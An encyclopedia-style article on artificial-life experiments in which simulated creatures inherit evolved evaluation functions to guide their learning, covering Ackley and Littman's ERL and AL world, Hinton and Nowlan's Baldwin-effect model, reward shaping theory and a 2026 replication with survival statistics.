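# Artificial-life experiments that evolved evaluation functions for learning agents

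## Learning when the only feedback is survival

Artificial-life researchers study living systems by building imitations of them, mostly as computer programs. Around 1990, several built simulated creatures that both evolved and learned. The population changed over generations through inheritance, mutation and selection, and each creature changed its behaviour while it lived. Learning needs some signal of what went well. In these experiments, that signal evolved along with everything else the creatures inherited, instead of being written by the programmer.

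David Ackley and Michael Littman of Bellcore, the research laboratory of the regional American telephone companies, created the best-known of these systems. Kevin Kelly's popular book *Out of Control* (1994) describes how Ackley showed their world to about 250 scientists at the Second Artificial Life Conference in 1990, in a comic video of smiley-faced creatures that chomped each other and bumped into walls. Their work, published in 1991, addressed the problem of how a creature can learn during its life when nothing in its world marks any action as right or wrong.

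Ackley explained the problem to Kelly by ranking teachers by how much they can tell a learner. A strong teacher knows the material and gives the learner the answer. A weaker one doesn't know the material but can recognize a right guess, and perhaps say whether the learner is getting closer. Ackley wanted the least informative teacher possible, and his answer was death.

In supervised learning, a program receives the correct output for each example and shifts its own output towards it. In reinforcement learning, the program receives a number for how good the result of its action was, but no indication of what action would have been better. Natural selection supplies only births and deaths. Over many generations these are enough to shape a population, but they don't by themselves let an individual learn. Death ends learning, and it doesn't identify which of several thousand earlier moves was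 the mistake. A parent is alive when its offspring are born, but no learning rule can use the birth unless the parent already has an internal mechanism that evaluates it as good.

Ackley and Littman addressed this problem by evolving the evaluation function that creatures learn from, a method they called evolutionary reinforcement learning (ERL). Each creature inherits a fixed function that turns what it senses into one number for how good its situation is, and it uses that number to guide its learning. A creature whose function scores food highly and predators badly will learn to eat and to flee, and its descendants will inherit the same function. A function with those scores reversed will tend to disappear along with the creatures that carry it. Selection therefore shapes learning indirectly, by acting on the inherited function. Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi instead had their networks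 inherit a source of training targets. Robinson and Bullinaria, who later experimented with this approach, describe it as auto-teaching with evolved self-supervision signals. The term "evolved evaluation" means any inherited internal signal that determines what an agent learns, so it covers both methods.

### Networks, genomes and rewards

A neural network, for the purposes of these experiments, is a function with adjustable numbers in it. Each unit of the network multiplies its inputs x by numbers called weights, w, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve f:

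y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

A creature learns by changing the weights in its network. Suppose one input equals 1 when a plant is directly ahead, and the output controls stepping forward. A large positive weight between them makes the creature walk up to plants, and a large negative weight makes it stay away. Several layers of units let it respond to combinations of inputs, such as a plant with a predator behind it.

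In the simplest scheme, the genome is a list of the weights a creature has at birth. A genetic algorithm, the standard program for simulating evolution, copies the parents' genomes into the next generation with changes. Mutation alters entries at random, and crossover joins the first part of one parent's list to the remaining part of another's. Learning changes a creature's working weights but not its genome, so its offspring start again from the inherited weights.

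In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward, and learning adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time. The reward for a good action often comes late, so many learning programs also estimate a value function, which gives the total reward to expect from a situation onwards. A creature three steps away from a plant has received no reward yet, but its position already has value. Experience keeps revising the value function but not the rule that assigns reward. In engineering a person usually writes that rule, and in animals evolution supplied it.

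### Fitness, and how an evaluation can diverge from it

Fitness is how well an agent meets the standard for selection, which experimenters have set in two ways. With explicit fitness, the experimenter computes a score, such as the amount of food eaten, and uses it to choose parents. With endogenous fitness, creatures that find food and avoid harm survive and reproduce while the others die, and fitness emerges from these events instead of a formula. Ackley and Littman's world, AL, used endogenous fitness.

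The choice matters because a score that looks sensible can fail to measure what keeps a population going. According to Kelly, Ackley edited the genes of some highly evolved creatures by hand so that they would exploit resources they had been ignoring. The edited creatures flourished as individuals and scored higher than any before them. But their populations were always smaller than those of the unedited creatures, and Ackley doubted that they would last more than 300 generations. This is an anecdote about one intervention, but a researcher who had ranked the creatures by individual success would have preferred the more fragile population.

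An agent's inherited evaluation ranks its situations and actions, but this ranking can differ from a ranking by how much each one actually contributes to fitness. Divergence is any disagreement between the two rankings. For example, high-calorie food is a standard case of what psychologists call a primary reinforcer, which de Font Reaulx describes as a stimulus that triggers reward signals innately. When calories are scarce, that reward encourages eating that also improves fitness. When food is plentiful, though, a third dessert still tastes good, although it no longer helps the eater survive or reproduce and may do the opposite.

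An evaluation function can diverge from fitness without harming the agent if it is wrong only about situations the agent never meets, and selection won't correct those errors. Divergence is also harder to measure when fitness is endogenous, because researchers can't look up how situations rank by fitness. They have to run the simulation, count the survivors, and infer how each situation affected survival.

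### The Baldwin effect

Agents that evolve and learn at the same time raise the older question of whether learning can influence evolution if offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. James Mark Baldwin argued in 1896 that it can, and Conwy Lloyd Morgan and Henry Fairfield Osborn made similar proposals that year. As Turney explains in *How to Shift Bias* (1996), they were replying to the Lamarckians, who held that organisms pass on the traits they acquire. Baldwin was especially concerned with complex instincts, because Darwinian evolution has to assemble them in small steps and it is hard to see how a partial instinct would be useful.

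Baldwin proposed that instinct can replace learning over many generations. An animal with a partial instinct can learn the rest of the behaviour, so the partial instinct already improves its chances. But learning takes time and energy and involves mistakes, so if the environment stays much the same, animals born with more of the behaviour will do better than those that must learn it. Learning affects which genes do well, but no learned change enters a genome, so the process is not Lamarckian even though its outcome looks that way.

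According to Downing's *Development and the Baldwin Effect* (2004), instinct replaces learning only if the environment is nearly static, learning has some disadvantage, and small changes in the genes correspond to small changes in behaviour. Downing doubts that brains meet the last condition, because the way an animal grows from its genome disrupts that correspondence. Simulated creatures whose genomes list their network weights meet it by construction.

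A computer can also write learned changes directly into the genome, which biology apparently cannot do. Ackley and Littman tested this Lamarckian inheritance in a separate experiment with about a million individuals on a parallel machine. Kelly reports that on the hard problems they chose, it found solutions almost twice as good as Darwinian inheritance did. The Baldwin effect concerns how much learning can contribute when learned changes are not written into the genome.

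### Hinton and Nowlan's model

Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan gave the first computational demonstration in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). They imagined an organism with a neural network of 20 possible connections that is useful only if every connection has the right setting. There are 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million, and only one is correct. A network with nineteen correct connections is no more useful than one with none, so selection can't favor networks that are closer to correct. Hinton and Nowlan compared the correct network to a needle in a haystack.

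They then gave each gene three possible forms. A gene can fix its connection correctly, fix it wrongly, or leave it open for learning. (The original labels are 1, 0 and ?.) Learning in this model is pure guesswork. On each trial the organism sets all its learnable connections at random, and if the whole network happens to come out right, it keeps those settings for life. It has 1,000 trials. Turney gives the fitness formula, which is an explicit one:

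F = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − i) / 1,000

Here i is the number of guesses the organism needed. An organism born with every connection correct has i = 0 and scores 20, while one that never succeeds scores 1.

Take a genome with 17 correct connections and three learnable ones. Three connections have 2³ = 8 possible settings, so each guess succeeds with probability 1/8 and the organism needs eight guesses on average, which gives a fitness of about 19.8. The chance that all 1,000 guesses fail is (7/8)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 10⁵⁸. In general, with W learnable connections and all others correct, Downing's formula gives the chance of success within a lifetime as

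1 − (1 − 0.5ᵂ)¹⁰⁰⁰

Combining the two formulas gives the following values.

| Learnable connections (all others correct) | Chance of success in 1,000 guesses | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 19.4 |
| 8 | 98% | 15.2 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 12 | 22% | 3.1 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.0 |

Without learning, every row except the first would read 1.0. Learning makes the average score rise a little with each connection that evolution fixes correctly, so the isolated spike now has a slope leading up to it. But a single wrongly fixed connection makes success impossible, and the organism then scores 1 however good its other genes are.

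Hinton and Nowlan started with 1,000 organisms, and each gene had a one-half chance of being learnable, a one-quarter chance of being correct and a one-quarter chance of being wrong. The chance of a genome with no wrong connection was 0.75²⁰, so only about three organisms in the first generation could have succeeded. Each of these would typically have had about thirteen learnable connections and an 11 percent chance of success. But an organism that succeeded early could have up to 20 times as many offspring as its neighbours, so its genes spread quickly. The wrong genes had disappeared by about the twentieth generation, according to Houghton's (2024) summary in *Cooperation as well as learning*. After 50 generations the population had produced 50,000 genomes, less than a twentieth of the number of possible settings, and average fitness was about 11.6.

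After 50 generations, the learnable genes seemed to have levelled off at about 45 percent, or nine per organism, and the other 55 percent were correct genes. Hinton and Nowlan remarked that selection hardly favours fixing the last few connections, and the table supports this, since going from five learnable connections to none raises average fitness only from 19.4 to 20. But that does not explain why the genes levelled off at nine, where fixing one more connection correctly would raise average fitness from about 11.6 to 15.2. Part of the reason is that the run was too short. Inman Harvey later ran the model for 500 generations, and Turney reports that the learnable genes kept declining but never vanished, because random mutation kept reintroducing them. The model clearly demonstrates that learning can help evolution find a solution, but it is much weaker evidence that instinct then takes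 over.

Hinton and Nowlan also made the stronger claim that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They argued that mating would break up a perfect genome faster than it could spread, leaving it with fewer than one perfect child on average. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014) recalculated this average in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* and found that it was slightly more than one. When a perfect genome crosses with a random one at a random point, the child is perfect about one time in 19, and a perfect genome mates about 20 times because its fitness is 20. In 100 simulated populations of 1,000 organisms without learning, the perfect genome took over completely in 14, each time in under 150 generations.

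The claim that populations without learning would never reach the solution was therefore wrong, although 86 of the 100 did not reach it. The slope remains, since it follows from the fitness formula. The correction refutes the idea that learning was indispensable, which had attracted scholars looking for an explanation of language or consciousness. Santos and colleagues added that clear empirical evidence for Baldwin effects in nature appeared to be lacking.

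The model also has a limitation that bears on where an agent's goals come from, which Hinton and Nowlan pointed out in a footnote. An organism that stops guessing at the right moment must be able to "recognize" that it has found the right network, and this ability "must precede the Baldwin effect". In the simulation, the programmer built in this ability by defining what counts as a solution. The genes determine only how much of the solution an organism is born with, so mutation cannot damage the ability to recognize it and selection cannot improve that ability, which never makes a mistake. Ackley, whom Hinton and Nowlan thank for discussions of their paper, later worked with Littman to put the definition of a solution in the genome, where evolution could get it wrong.

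## How Ackley and Littman's agents learned from inherited goals

Ackley and Littman gave each agent two neural networks. The evaluation network, which is inherited and stays the same from birth to death, scores the agent's situation. The action network chooses the agent's moves, and its weights change as the agent learns. The agent adjusts its action network to make its last move more likely in the same circumstances if the evaluation rises, or less likely if the evaluation falls.

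Ackley and Littman described this method and AL, the simulated world in which they tried it, in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1992), a chapter that many authors date to 1991. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, who rebuilt the system in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), complain that the chapter reports few settings, no learning rates and no formal description of the networks' inputs. They filled the gaps with values of their own, so their numbers show how a world of this kind can work but are not necessarily the ones Ackley and Littman used.

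### The world

AL is a flat grid of cells. Plants provide food, walls block movement, trees offer shelter and carnivores hunt the agents. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo use a grid of 100 by 100 cells, with walls around the edge and scattered inside. Plants sprout at random except where they are already crowded, and trees occasionally die while new ones appear. Carnivores chase agents within six cells and otherwise wander at random. An agent can see only four cells away, so a carnivore can start a chase before the agent can see it.

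Each agent has a store of energy and a health level, and it dies when either reaches zero. Moving uses energy, and eating plants or corpses restores it. Carnivores and collisions with walls damage health. In the 2026 version, a full store is 100 units and a move uses 0.3, so an agent that starts full can make about 333 moves without eating. One plant refills the store completely, and a corpse provides 50 units. Each attack or collision removes a tenth of full health. An agent that climbs a tree becomes invisible to carnivores, but it has nothing to eat there and can't go anywhere until it climbs down.

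An agent with enough energy reproduces. It either clones itself, which gives the child a mutated copy of its genome, or mates with a nearby agent, and crossover combines their genomes. In the 2026 version, reproduction requires 60 units of energy and uses 50, so an agent with a full store can have one child but must gain more energy before having a second.

### What an agent senses and inherits

An agent looks along the grid in the four compass directions. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo give it six inputs for each direction, one each for an empty cell, a wall, a plant, a tree, a carnivore and another agent. An input is 1 when the nearest thing of that type is in the next cell, falls in equal steps to 0.5 at a distance of four cells, and is 0 when there is none in range. Three more inputs give the agent's health, its energy and whether it is in a tree. The last of the 28 inputs is a constant 1, which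 lets a network shift its output up or down whatever the agent senses. The agent can't sense diagonally, so it can't detect a carnivore one cell north and one cell east of it.

Both networks receive the same inputs, and each has a single layer of weights. The evaluation network has one output. The action network has two, each producing a 0 or a 1, and the four possible pairs stand for moves north, east, south and west. The agent eats when it moves into a plant and climbs when it moves into a tree.

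The two networks have 84 weights between them, connecting 28 inputs to three outputs. A third of the weights define what the agent counts as an improvement, and the rest define how it behaves before it has learned anything. The genome contains both sets. Learning changes only the agent's working action weights, and its offspring don't inherit those changes, so the child of an expert forager starts with the action weights its parent had at birth, apart from mutation and crossover. The evaluation weights stay fixed for life, so an agent born with an evaluation that rises near carnivores keeps it even after being bitten repeatedly.

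Nolfi and Floreano (1999) note in *Learning and Evolution* that an individual constantly receives information through its senses, but that this information indicates only very indirectly how well the individual is doing or how it should change. They cite Ackley and Littman's work for the idea that evolution may be able to convert this information into reinforcement signals. In Ackley and Littman's agents, the evaluation network performs this conversion.

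### One step in an agent's life

At each time step an agent goes through the same sequence:

1. It senses its surroundings and its own condition.
2. It feeds these inputs to its evaluation network and obtains a number, e(t).
3. It subtracts the previous evaluation, which gives r(t) = e(t) − e(t−1).
4. It uses r(t) to adjust the action network's response to the previous inputs.
5. It feeds the current inputs to the adjusted action network and makes a move.

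The adjustment applies to the previous step because an agent can't evaluate a move until it has sensed the result. The agent therefore has to remember its last inputs, move and evaluation. A newborn has no previous evaluation, so it moves once before it learns anything.

Invented weights make the sequence concrete. Suppose an agent's evaluation depends only on p, the input for a plant to the east, and on h, its energy as a fraction of a full store:

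e = 1.2p + 2h − 1.2

(This leaves out the output curve f, which only rises and so never changes which of two situations scores higher.) The agent has 30 percent of its energy left and sees a plant two cells to the east. With the input values from the 2026 version, p is 0.83 and the evaluation is 1.0 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0.4. The agent moves east, so the plant is now in the next cell. There, p is 1 and the evaluation is 0.6 if we ignore the small amount of energy the move uses. The evaluation has risen by 0.2, so the agent adjusts its action network to make moving east more likely when a plant is two cells to the east.

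The agent moves east again and eats the plant. With the plant gone, p falls to 0, but the energy store is now full, so h rises to 1. The evaluation is now 0 + 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, another improvement of 0.2, and the agent learns to step onto plants as well as approach them.

That second lesson depends on the balance between the two weights. Eating removes the plant from sight, which lowers the evaluation by 1.2, so the agent learns to eat only if the energy it gains raises the evaluation by more. If a mutation reduced the energy weight from 2 to 1, the same meal would change the evaluation by −1.2 + 0.7 = −0.5, and the agent would learn to walk up to plants but not eat them. The original weights also fail when the agent is less hungry. At 50 percent energy, a meal changes the evaluation by −1.2 + 1.0 = −0.2, so the agent learns to leave the plant alone, although in the 2026 version it needs 60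 percent energy to have a child. Preferences for being near food and for being full are each sensible, but combining them can produce an evaluation that favors behavior that reduces fitness.

An agent learns by comparing each evaluation with the next, so it cannot learn from an attack that kills it. It can learn to avoid carnivores only from earlier events, such as a carnivore getting closer or a loss of health it survives, and only if its evaluation falls when these happen.

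### Turning success and failure into targets

Neural networks usually learn by back-propagation, which adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to a target. An AL agent has no target, because a rise in evaluation doesn't identify the best move. So Ackley and Littman used complementary reinforcement back-propagation (CRBP), which creates a target from the agent's own action.

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, describe how CRBP chooses actions. Each output unit has an activation between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its bit will be 1. This randomness lets the agent try different moves in the same situation. After a success, CRBP uses the bits the agent produced as the target, and after a failure it uses their complement, with each bit flipped.

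Suppose the pairs of bits stand for north (00), east (01), west (10) and south (11), and that when the agent sees the plant its two activations are 0.4 and 0.7. The chance of moving east is the chance that the first bit is 0 and the second is 1, or 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 percent. The agent happens to move east. If the evaluation rises, the target is 01, and if it falls, the target is 10. The table assumes that training moves each activation a quarter of the way to its target. (All the numbers are invented.)

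| Move | Before learning | If the move east improved the evaluation | If the move east worsened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (00) | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| East (01) | 42% | 54% | 24% |
| West (10) | 12% | 7% | 26% |
| South (11) | 28% | 23% | 29% |

After a success, the agent concentrates on the move that worked. After a failure, its four moves become almost equally likely, so it explores rather than switching to the opposite move, even though that move supplied the target. This is reasonable, because one move's failure is weak evidence about which of the other three is right. If every move fails for a while, a bit that came out 1 gets a target of 0, and vice versa, so both activations drift towards one half.

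The direction that the complement stands for also depends on an arbitrary choice of coding. In this example it is the opposite direction. If 10 stood for south and 11 for west, the same learning rule would respond to a failed move east by pushing the network towards south instead.

Ackley and Littman added a form of rehearsal. After a success, the agent repeats the adjustment until a fresh random draw from its network produces the successful move again. After a failure, it repeats the adjustment until a fresh draw produces a different move. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's 2026 version keeps rehearsal and stops it after 20 repetitions. A habitual move that succeeds needs little rehearsal, since the next draw will probably repeat it anyway. Rehearsal lasts longer, and changes the agent most, when a rare move succeeds or a strong habit fails. This matters because an agent may meet only a few carnivores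 before one kills it.

The two versions can differ in how strongly they penalize a failure. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo base their update on REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It treats a success in the same way as CRBP. After a failure, CRBP pushes the network towards the complement of the chosen bits, while REINFORCE pushes it away from the chosen bits, which is the same direction but a different amount. Suppose a unit with an activation of 0.9 produces a 1 and the evaluation then falls. CRBP sets the target to 0, giving an error of 0.9, while the push under REINFORCE is proportional to 1 − 0.9, or 0.1. If training is proportional to these amounts, each CRBP adjustment weakens this strong habit nine times as much as a REINFORCE adjustment, before counting any rehearsal. This makes it hard to draw conclusions about evolved evaluations in general from differences between the 2026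 results and the original ones.

### What the learning rule ignores

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo use only the sign of r(t), so a rise in the evaluation from 0.4 to 0.6 has the same effect as a rise from 0.4 to 0.41. Basic CRBP, in which the only outcomes are success and failure, has this property too. Rescaling an evaluation therefore doesn't change what such an agent learns as long as the ranking of situations stays the same, so comparing rankings is the right way to look for divergence.

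Ignoring the size of changes in the evaluation can mislead the agent when results are uncertain. For example, a move might improve the evaluation slightly nine times out of ten and lead to a serious injury the tenth time. The agent would strengthen the move nine times for every time it weakened it, although a learner that averaged the changes might well avoid it. Evolution can't fix this by making the evaluation fall further after an injury, because the agent would still count the larger fall as one failure. It would have to change how the evaluation ranks situations so that the small improvements no longer counted as improvements.

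With the invented weights above, a step across empty ground uses 0.3 percent of the agent's energy and lowers its evaluation by 0.006. CRBP treats this drop like any other failure, so an agent that finds no food becomes less and less consistent in its moves. That could help it search. But the adjustments also change weights the agent uses in other situations, such as those on the constant input, so a long walk without food could damage useful habits.

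The rule also can't distinguish what the agent caused from what happened by chance. If a plant sprouts beside an agent, the agent becomes more likely to repeat its last move. If a carnivore gains on it, the agent becomes less likely to repeat its last move, even if running in that direction was its best chance. The effects of such accidents cancel out over many steps if they are unrelated to the moves, but an agent in AL may not live that long.

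### Whether the evaluation is a reward or a value

The evaluation network has features of both a reward function and a value function. It resembles a reward function because the agent inherits it, can't revise it and has nothing more basic to check it against. But a value function is also a number attached to a situation, and learning programs commonly use changes in value as a signal. They compute the temporal-difference error:

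δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the old situation, s′ the new one, R the reward and V the value function. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If R is 0, γ is 1 and V is the inherited evaluation, the error is e(t) − e(t−1), the ERL signal. Most such programs also use the error to correct V, so its mistakes diminish with experience, but an ERL agent corrects only its action network.

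Staying alive is clearly a reward in AL. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo formalize the agent's objective as maximizing its expected lifespan, with the same positive reward for every step it survives. But the learning rule doesn't use this reward. The reward would be useless to an agent that looks only one step ahead, because every move the agent survives would earn the same amount.

Adding up the ERL signal over a life makes its nature clearer. Neither Ackley and Littman's chapter nor the 2026 paper is the source of the argument that follows, which applies later theory to their learning rule. For a life that runs from time 0 to time T, the total is

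[e(1) − e(0)] + [e(2) − e(1)] + … + [e(T) − e(T−1)] = e(T) − e(0)

Every evaluation between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel, and the sum is said to telescope. In the plant example, an agent that starts four cells away has successive evaluations of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and, after eating, 0.8. Its total is 0.8. An agent that retreated twice along the way and took four more steps would have the same total, ignoring the energy used. A route that returns to the same situation therefore cannot increase the total.

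Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied signals of this form in 1999. Engineers often add bonuses to a reward to help a program learn, but a careless bonus can teach it to collect the bonus instead of doing the task. Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the situation, never changes which policies are best. Φ is called a potential, and adding such a bonus is called potential-based reward shaping. When γ is 1, the proof applies only if every life ends in a final state with the same potential, so that the sum of the bonuses doesn't depend on how the life ended.

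The ERL signal is a shaping bonus with γ equal to 1 and the evaluation as the potential, but it has no underlying reward to supplement. A perfect learner that maximized the signal's total over its whole life would not be pursuing anything like fitness. If death counted as a situation with an evaluation of 0, the total for every life would be −e(0) whatever the agent did, so the learner would have no reason to prefer eating to starving. In ERL as described, the sum stops at the last evaluation before death, so the learner would aim for a high evaluation in its final moment, however soon that moment came.

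ERL agents still learn something useful, because each adjustment depends on a single difference rather than the sum, so later differences can't cancel it. When an agent retreats from a plant, it immediately weakens its tendency to retreat, and when it approaches again, it strengthens its tendency to approach. The two signals sum to zero, but the adjustments apply to different moves in different situations, so the agent ends up more likely to approach in both.

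How far ahead a learner looks therefore determines what the evaluation is for it. For a learner that discounts future signals by γ over a life without end, collecting the terms for each evaluation gives

−e(0) + (1 − γ) × [e(1) + γe(2) + γ²e(3) + …]

The agent can't change e(0). If γ is between 0 and 1, the remaining terms form a discounted total of the evaluations themselves, so the evaluation works as an ordinary reward for being in good situations. If γ is 0, only e(1) remains, and the learner tries to reach the best-scoring situation one move away. An ERL agent does this, as does a program that uses a value function to pick its next move. The choice of γ also matters for later systems that use the same signal. *The Ecosystem Path to General AI* describes Ecotwin, a simulator in which animals have a "happiness network" and the reward for reinforcement learning is the change in happiness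 between time steps. A learner there that plans ahead with a discount factor would treat happiness as a reward, even if the happiness came from the same kind of network as an ERL agent's evaluations.

### What evolution has to supply

Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, observed that learning would be simple if each action were followed by an evaluation of that action alone. But actions also have delayed effects, which make learning harder. In ERL, the agents face only the simple version of the problem, because the harder part is left to evolution, which must produce an evaluation that already accounts for delayed effects.

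If the plant input is removed from the invented evaluation, the agent values only energy. It learns to step onto an adjacent plant, because that step feeds it. The step before that uses a little energy and brings none, so it counts as a failure. A program with a learned value function would eventually learn to take the earlier step too, as the value of the meal spread back to the cells around the plant. The ERL agent never will, and its descendants can learn to approach distant plants only after a mutation gives the sight of a nearby plant value in itself.

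Detours are even harder, because an agent may have to move away from a plant to get around a wall. Its evaluation falls with the first step, so it learns not to take it. An evaluation could score the gap in the wall more highly than the cell facing the plant, but an agent that sees only along four lines and has no memory of the landscape usually can't tell the two places apart.

A single layer of weights restricts the evaluation further, because each input's effect on the score doesn't depend on the other inputs. Being in a tree is valuable when a carnivore is near and wasteful when an agent is starving in safety, but the weight on that input can't be positive in one case and negative in the other. The weights on health, energy and carnivores can't correct this, because they change the score equally whether or not the agent is in a tree. A network with another layer could represent the combination,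 but evolution would have to find good values for more weights.

Reproduction creates a problem that no choice of weights fully solves. A perfect evaluation for a one-step learner would add the children an agent has already had to those it can still expect, but none of the 28 inputs in the 2026 version records a birth. The parent can sense only that it has lost 50 units of energy, and perhaps that another agent is now beside it. With the invented energy weight of 2, the loss lowers the evaluation by 1.0, so the agent learns to avoid the move that led to the birth. That move may be the meal that gave the parent enough energy to reproduce, depending on when the program subtracts the 50 units. Scoring nearby agents highly could offset the drop, but it would also attract the parent to agents that are not its children and compete with it for food.

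Evolution can meet some of these demands through the action network, because it sets that network's starting weights as well as the evaluation network. An agent born with a strong tendency to walk towards plants will eat even if its evaluation does not reward eating. Selection acts on the agent's behaviour, which combines what it inherited with what it has learned since birth. Good starting weights can therefore hide a bad evaluation from selection, an effect called shielding. A good evaluation can make up for poor starting weights, but only if the agent lives long enough to learn from it.

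## Did populations with inherited goals survive longer?

Ackley and Littman tested ERL by comparing five kinds of population in AL. One used the full method, with both evolution and learning. Another evolved but could not learn, so its agents kept their inborn action weights for life. A third learned but did not evolve. The two baselines were agents with fixed random weights and agents that walked at random. Ackley and Littman measured roughly how long each population lasted before its last member died.

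Populations with both learning and evolution survived longest. Those with learning alone came close, and those with evolution alone died out much sooner. This order is odd because, in ERL, evolution supplies the goals that agents learn to pursue. Without evolution, agents were learning to pursue random goals, yet their populations lasted much longer than those whose behaviour evolution could improve directly.

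The poor result for evolution alone is the easier part to explain. With an explicit fitness function, an experimenter can always pick the best agents of a generation as parents, however bad they all are. In artificial life with endogenous fitness, agents must survive long enough to reproduce, so evolution ends if the founders starve before they have children. Evolution also has fewer chances to change behavior, since genomes change only at births, while a learner can adjust its weights after nearly every move.

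The original ranking's reliability is hard to judge because, as Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo point out, Ackley and Littman reported no variance estimates, confidence intervals or statistical tests. Populations in a world like AL can die out through bad luck, so a strategy can look better on average because a few of its runs went well. Without a measure of the spread, readers can't tell whether the small gap between ERL and learning alone was real.

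### The comparison repeated in 2026

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran each of the five strategies 4,000 times in their open-source version of AL. They gave every strategy the same 4,000 sets of starting conditions, so a lucky layout of plants could not favour one over another. A trial ended when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps, a limit they set because of their hardware.

If a population is still alive at the 2,000-step limit, its extinction time is unknown, and statisticians call the result censored. Leaving these trials out would bias the comparison against the strategies that survive best, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo used the restricted mean survival time, which is the average number of steps survived within the first 2,000. For example, if three populations would last 500, 1,000 and 5,000 steps, their ordinary mean is about 2,167, but their restricted mean is about 1,167 because the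 last population's survival time is capped at 2,000.

| Strategy | Restricted mean (steps) | Median (steps) | Still alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 888 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 844 | 8.7% |
| Fixed weights | 905 | 799 | 3.3% |
| Random walk | 864 | 766 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 748 | 2.3% |

The top of the ranking matches the original. Evolution alone came last, behind agents that walked at random. The 95 percent confidence intervals extend at most about 15 steps either side of each mean and none overlap, so even the smaller gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

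The restricted mean may understate the gap between ERL and learning alone. The ERL average is only 6 percent higher, but 479 ERL populations reached step 2,000 compared with 347 for learning alone, which is 38 percent more. Each of these populations counts as 2,000 steps, however much longer it would have survived. If they had all lasted 100,000 steps, the true means would be about 12,800 for ERL and 9,500 for learning alone, and the early extinctions would barely affect them. Long survival is possible in AL. According to *Out of Control*, successful individuals in the original world lived for 25,000 steps, more than twelve times the length of a 2026 trial.

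### What evolution added to learning

Four of the strategies cover every combination of evolution and learning, so their means show how the two processes interact.

| | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|
| Without evolution | 905 | 1,015 |
| With evolution | 837 | 1,075 |

Evolution shortened populations' average survival by 69 steps when their agents could not learn, but lengthened it by 61 steps when they could. If the effects of evolution and learning had been additive, ERL populations would have survived an average of about 946 steps instead of 1,075.

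Better goals would produce this pattern, because an evaluation network has no effect on an agent that can't learn, so improving it should help only populations that learn. But evolution also changes the starting weights of the action network, and mutation can damage them. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo used a mutation rate of 0.05. If each weight had a 5 percent chance of changing, which they don't specify, about 94 percent of children would have at least one of their 56 action weights changed. Selection needs generations to remove the harmful changes, and half of the evolution-only populations were extinct by step 748.

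Learners may be able to repair some of this damage during their lives. But repair alone would only reduce the harm from evolution towards zero, so the extra 61 steps suggest that ERL agents also inherited something useful. It could have been better goals, or starting weights that made good behaviour easier to learn.

ERL populations survived longer than the others, but both experiments changed inherited goals and inherited behaviour together, so they can't show how much of the advantage came from the goals. Evolving only the evaluation network and giving every newborn random action weights could separate the two effects, but neither experiment included such a population.

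### How random goals could help

If the founders' evaluation weights are drawn at random, with positive and negative values equally likely, an evaluation that rises when an agent eats is as likely as one with all the signs reversed, which falls when the agent eats. An agent with the first evaluation learns to eat plants, while an agent with the second learns to leave them alone. Random goals therefore encourage harmful behaviour as often as useful behaviour. The two effects did not cancel out in the 2026 trials, where learning-only populations lasted 109 steps longer than populations with fixed weights.

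A population's survival may plausibly depend almost entirely on its best founders rather than its typical ones, though neither experiment tested this. Founders with harmful goals die early, but the trial continues as long as any agent is alive. The rules that Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe don't include death from old age, so a single founder that learns to feed itself and avoid injury could keep a trial going to the end. Learning with random goals would then make agents' outcomes more varied without improving them on average, and the added variety would tend to lengthen a population's measured survival because only the last death counts.

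Some invented numbers show what the hypothesis requires. If useful goals need the right sign on five weights, and each sign is right half the time, one founder in 32 has useful goals. Among 100 founders, the chance that at least one has them is

1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

If a useful goal needs five correct signs, the chance that at least one of 20 random founders has such a goal is 47 percent. If it needs ten, the chance is only 9 percent even with 100 founders. The explanation therefore works only if useful goals are fairly common among random ones. This is more plausible with a single layer of weights, because a few signs largely determine what the agent prefers. But correct signs aren't always enough, because the sizes of the weights also have to be balanced. The 2026 paper doesn't give the number of founders in each trial, so the calculation can't be repeated with the actual values.

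The results for agents that never learn fit this hypothesis. Agents with fixed weights differ from one another, and a few may be born with a tendency to walk towards plants. Random walkers all follow the same rule, so none has a lasting advantage, and their populations died out 42 steps sooner on average than populations with fixed weights. This result also counts against the rival explanation that learning helps merely by breaking bad habits, such as walking into the same wall until the damage is fatal, because random walkers have no such habits and still did worse.

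A lucky founder's effect on the population also depends on where newborns get their weights. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo don't explain this, though they describe the learning-only strategy as having "no evolutionary inheritance". If newborns get new random weights, every birth is another chance to draw useful goals, but the founder's goals disappear when it dies. If newborns get exact copies of a parent's original weights, useful goals can spread through the population. There would then still be selection among the founders' genomes, and "learning only" would mean learning without mutation or crossover.

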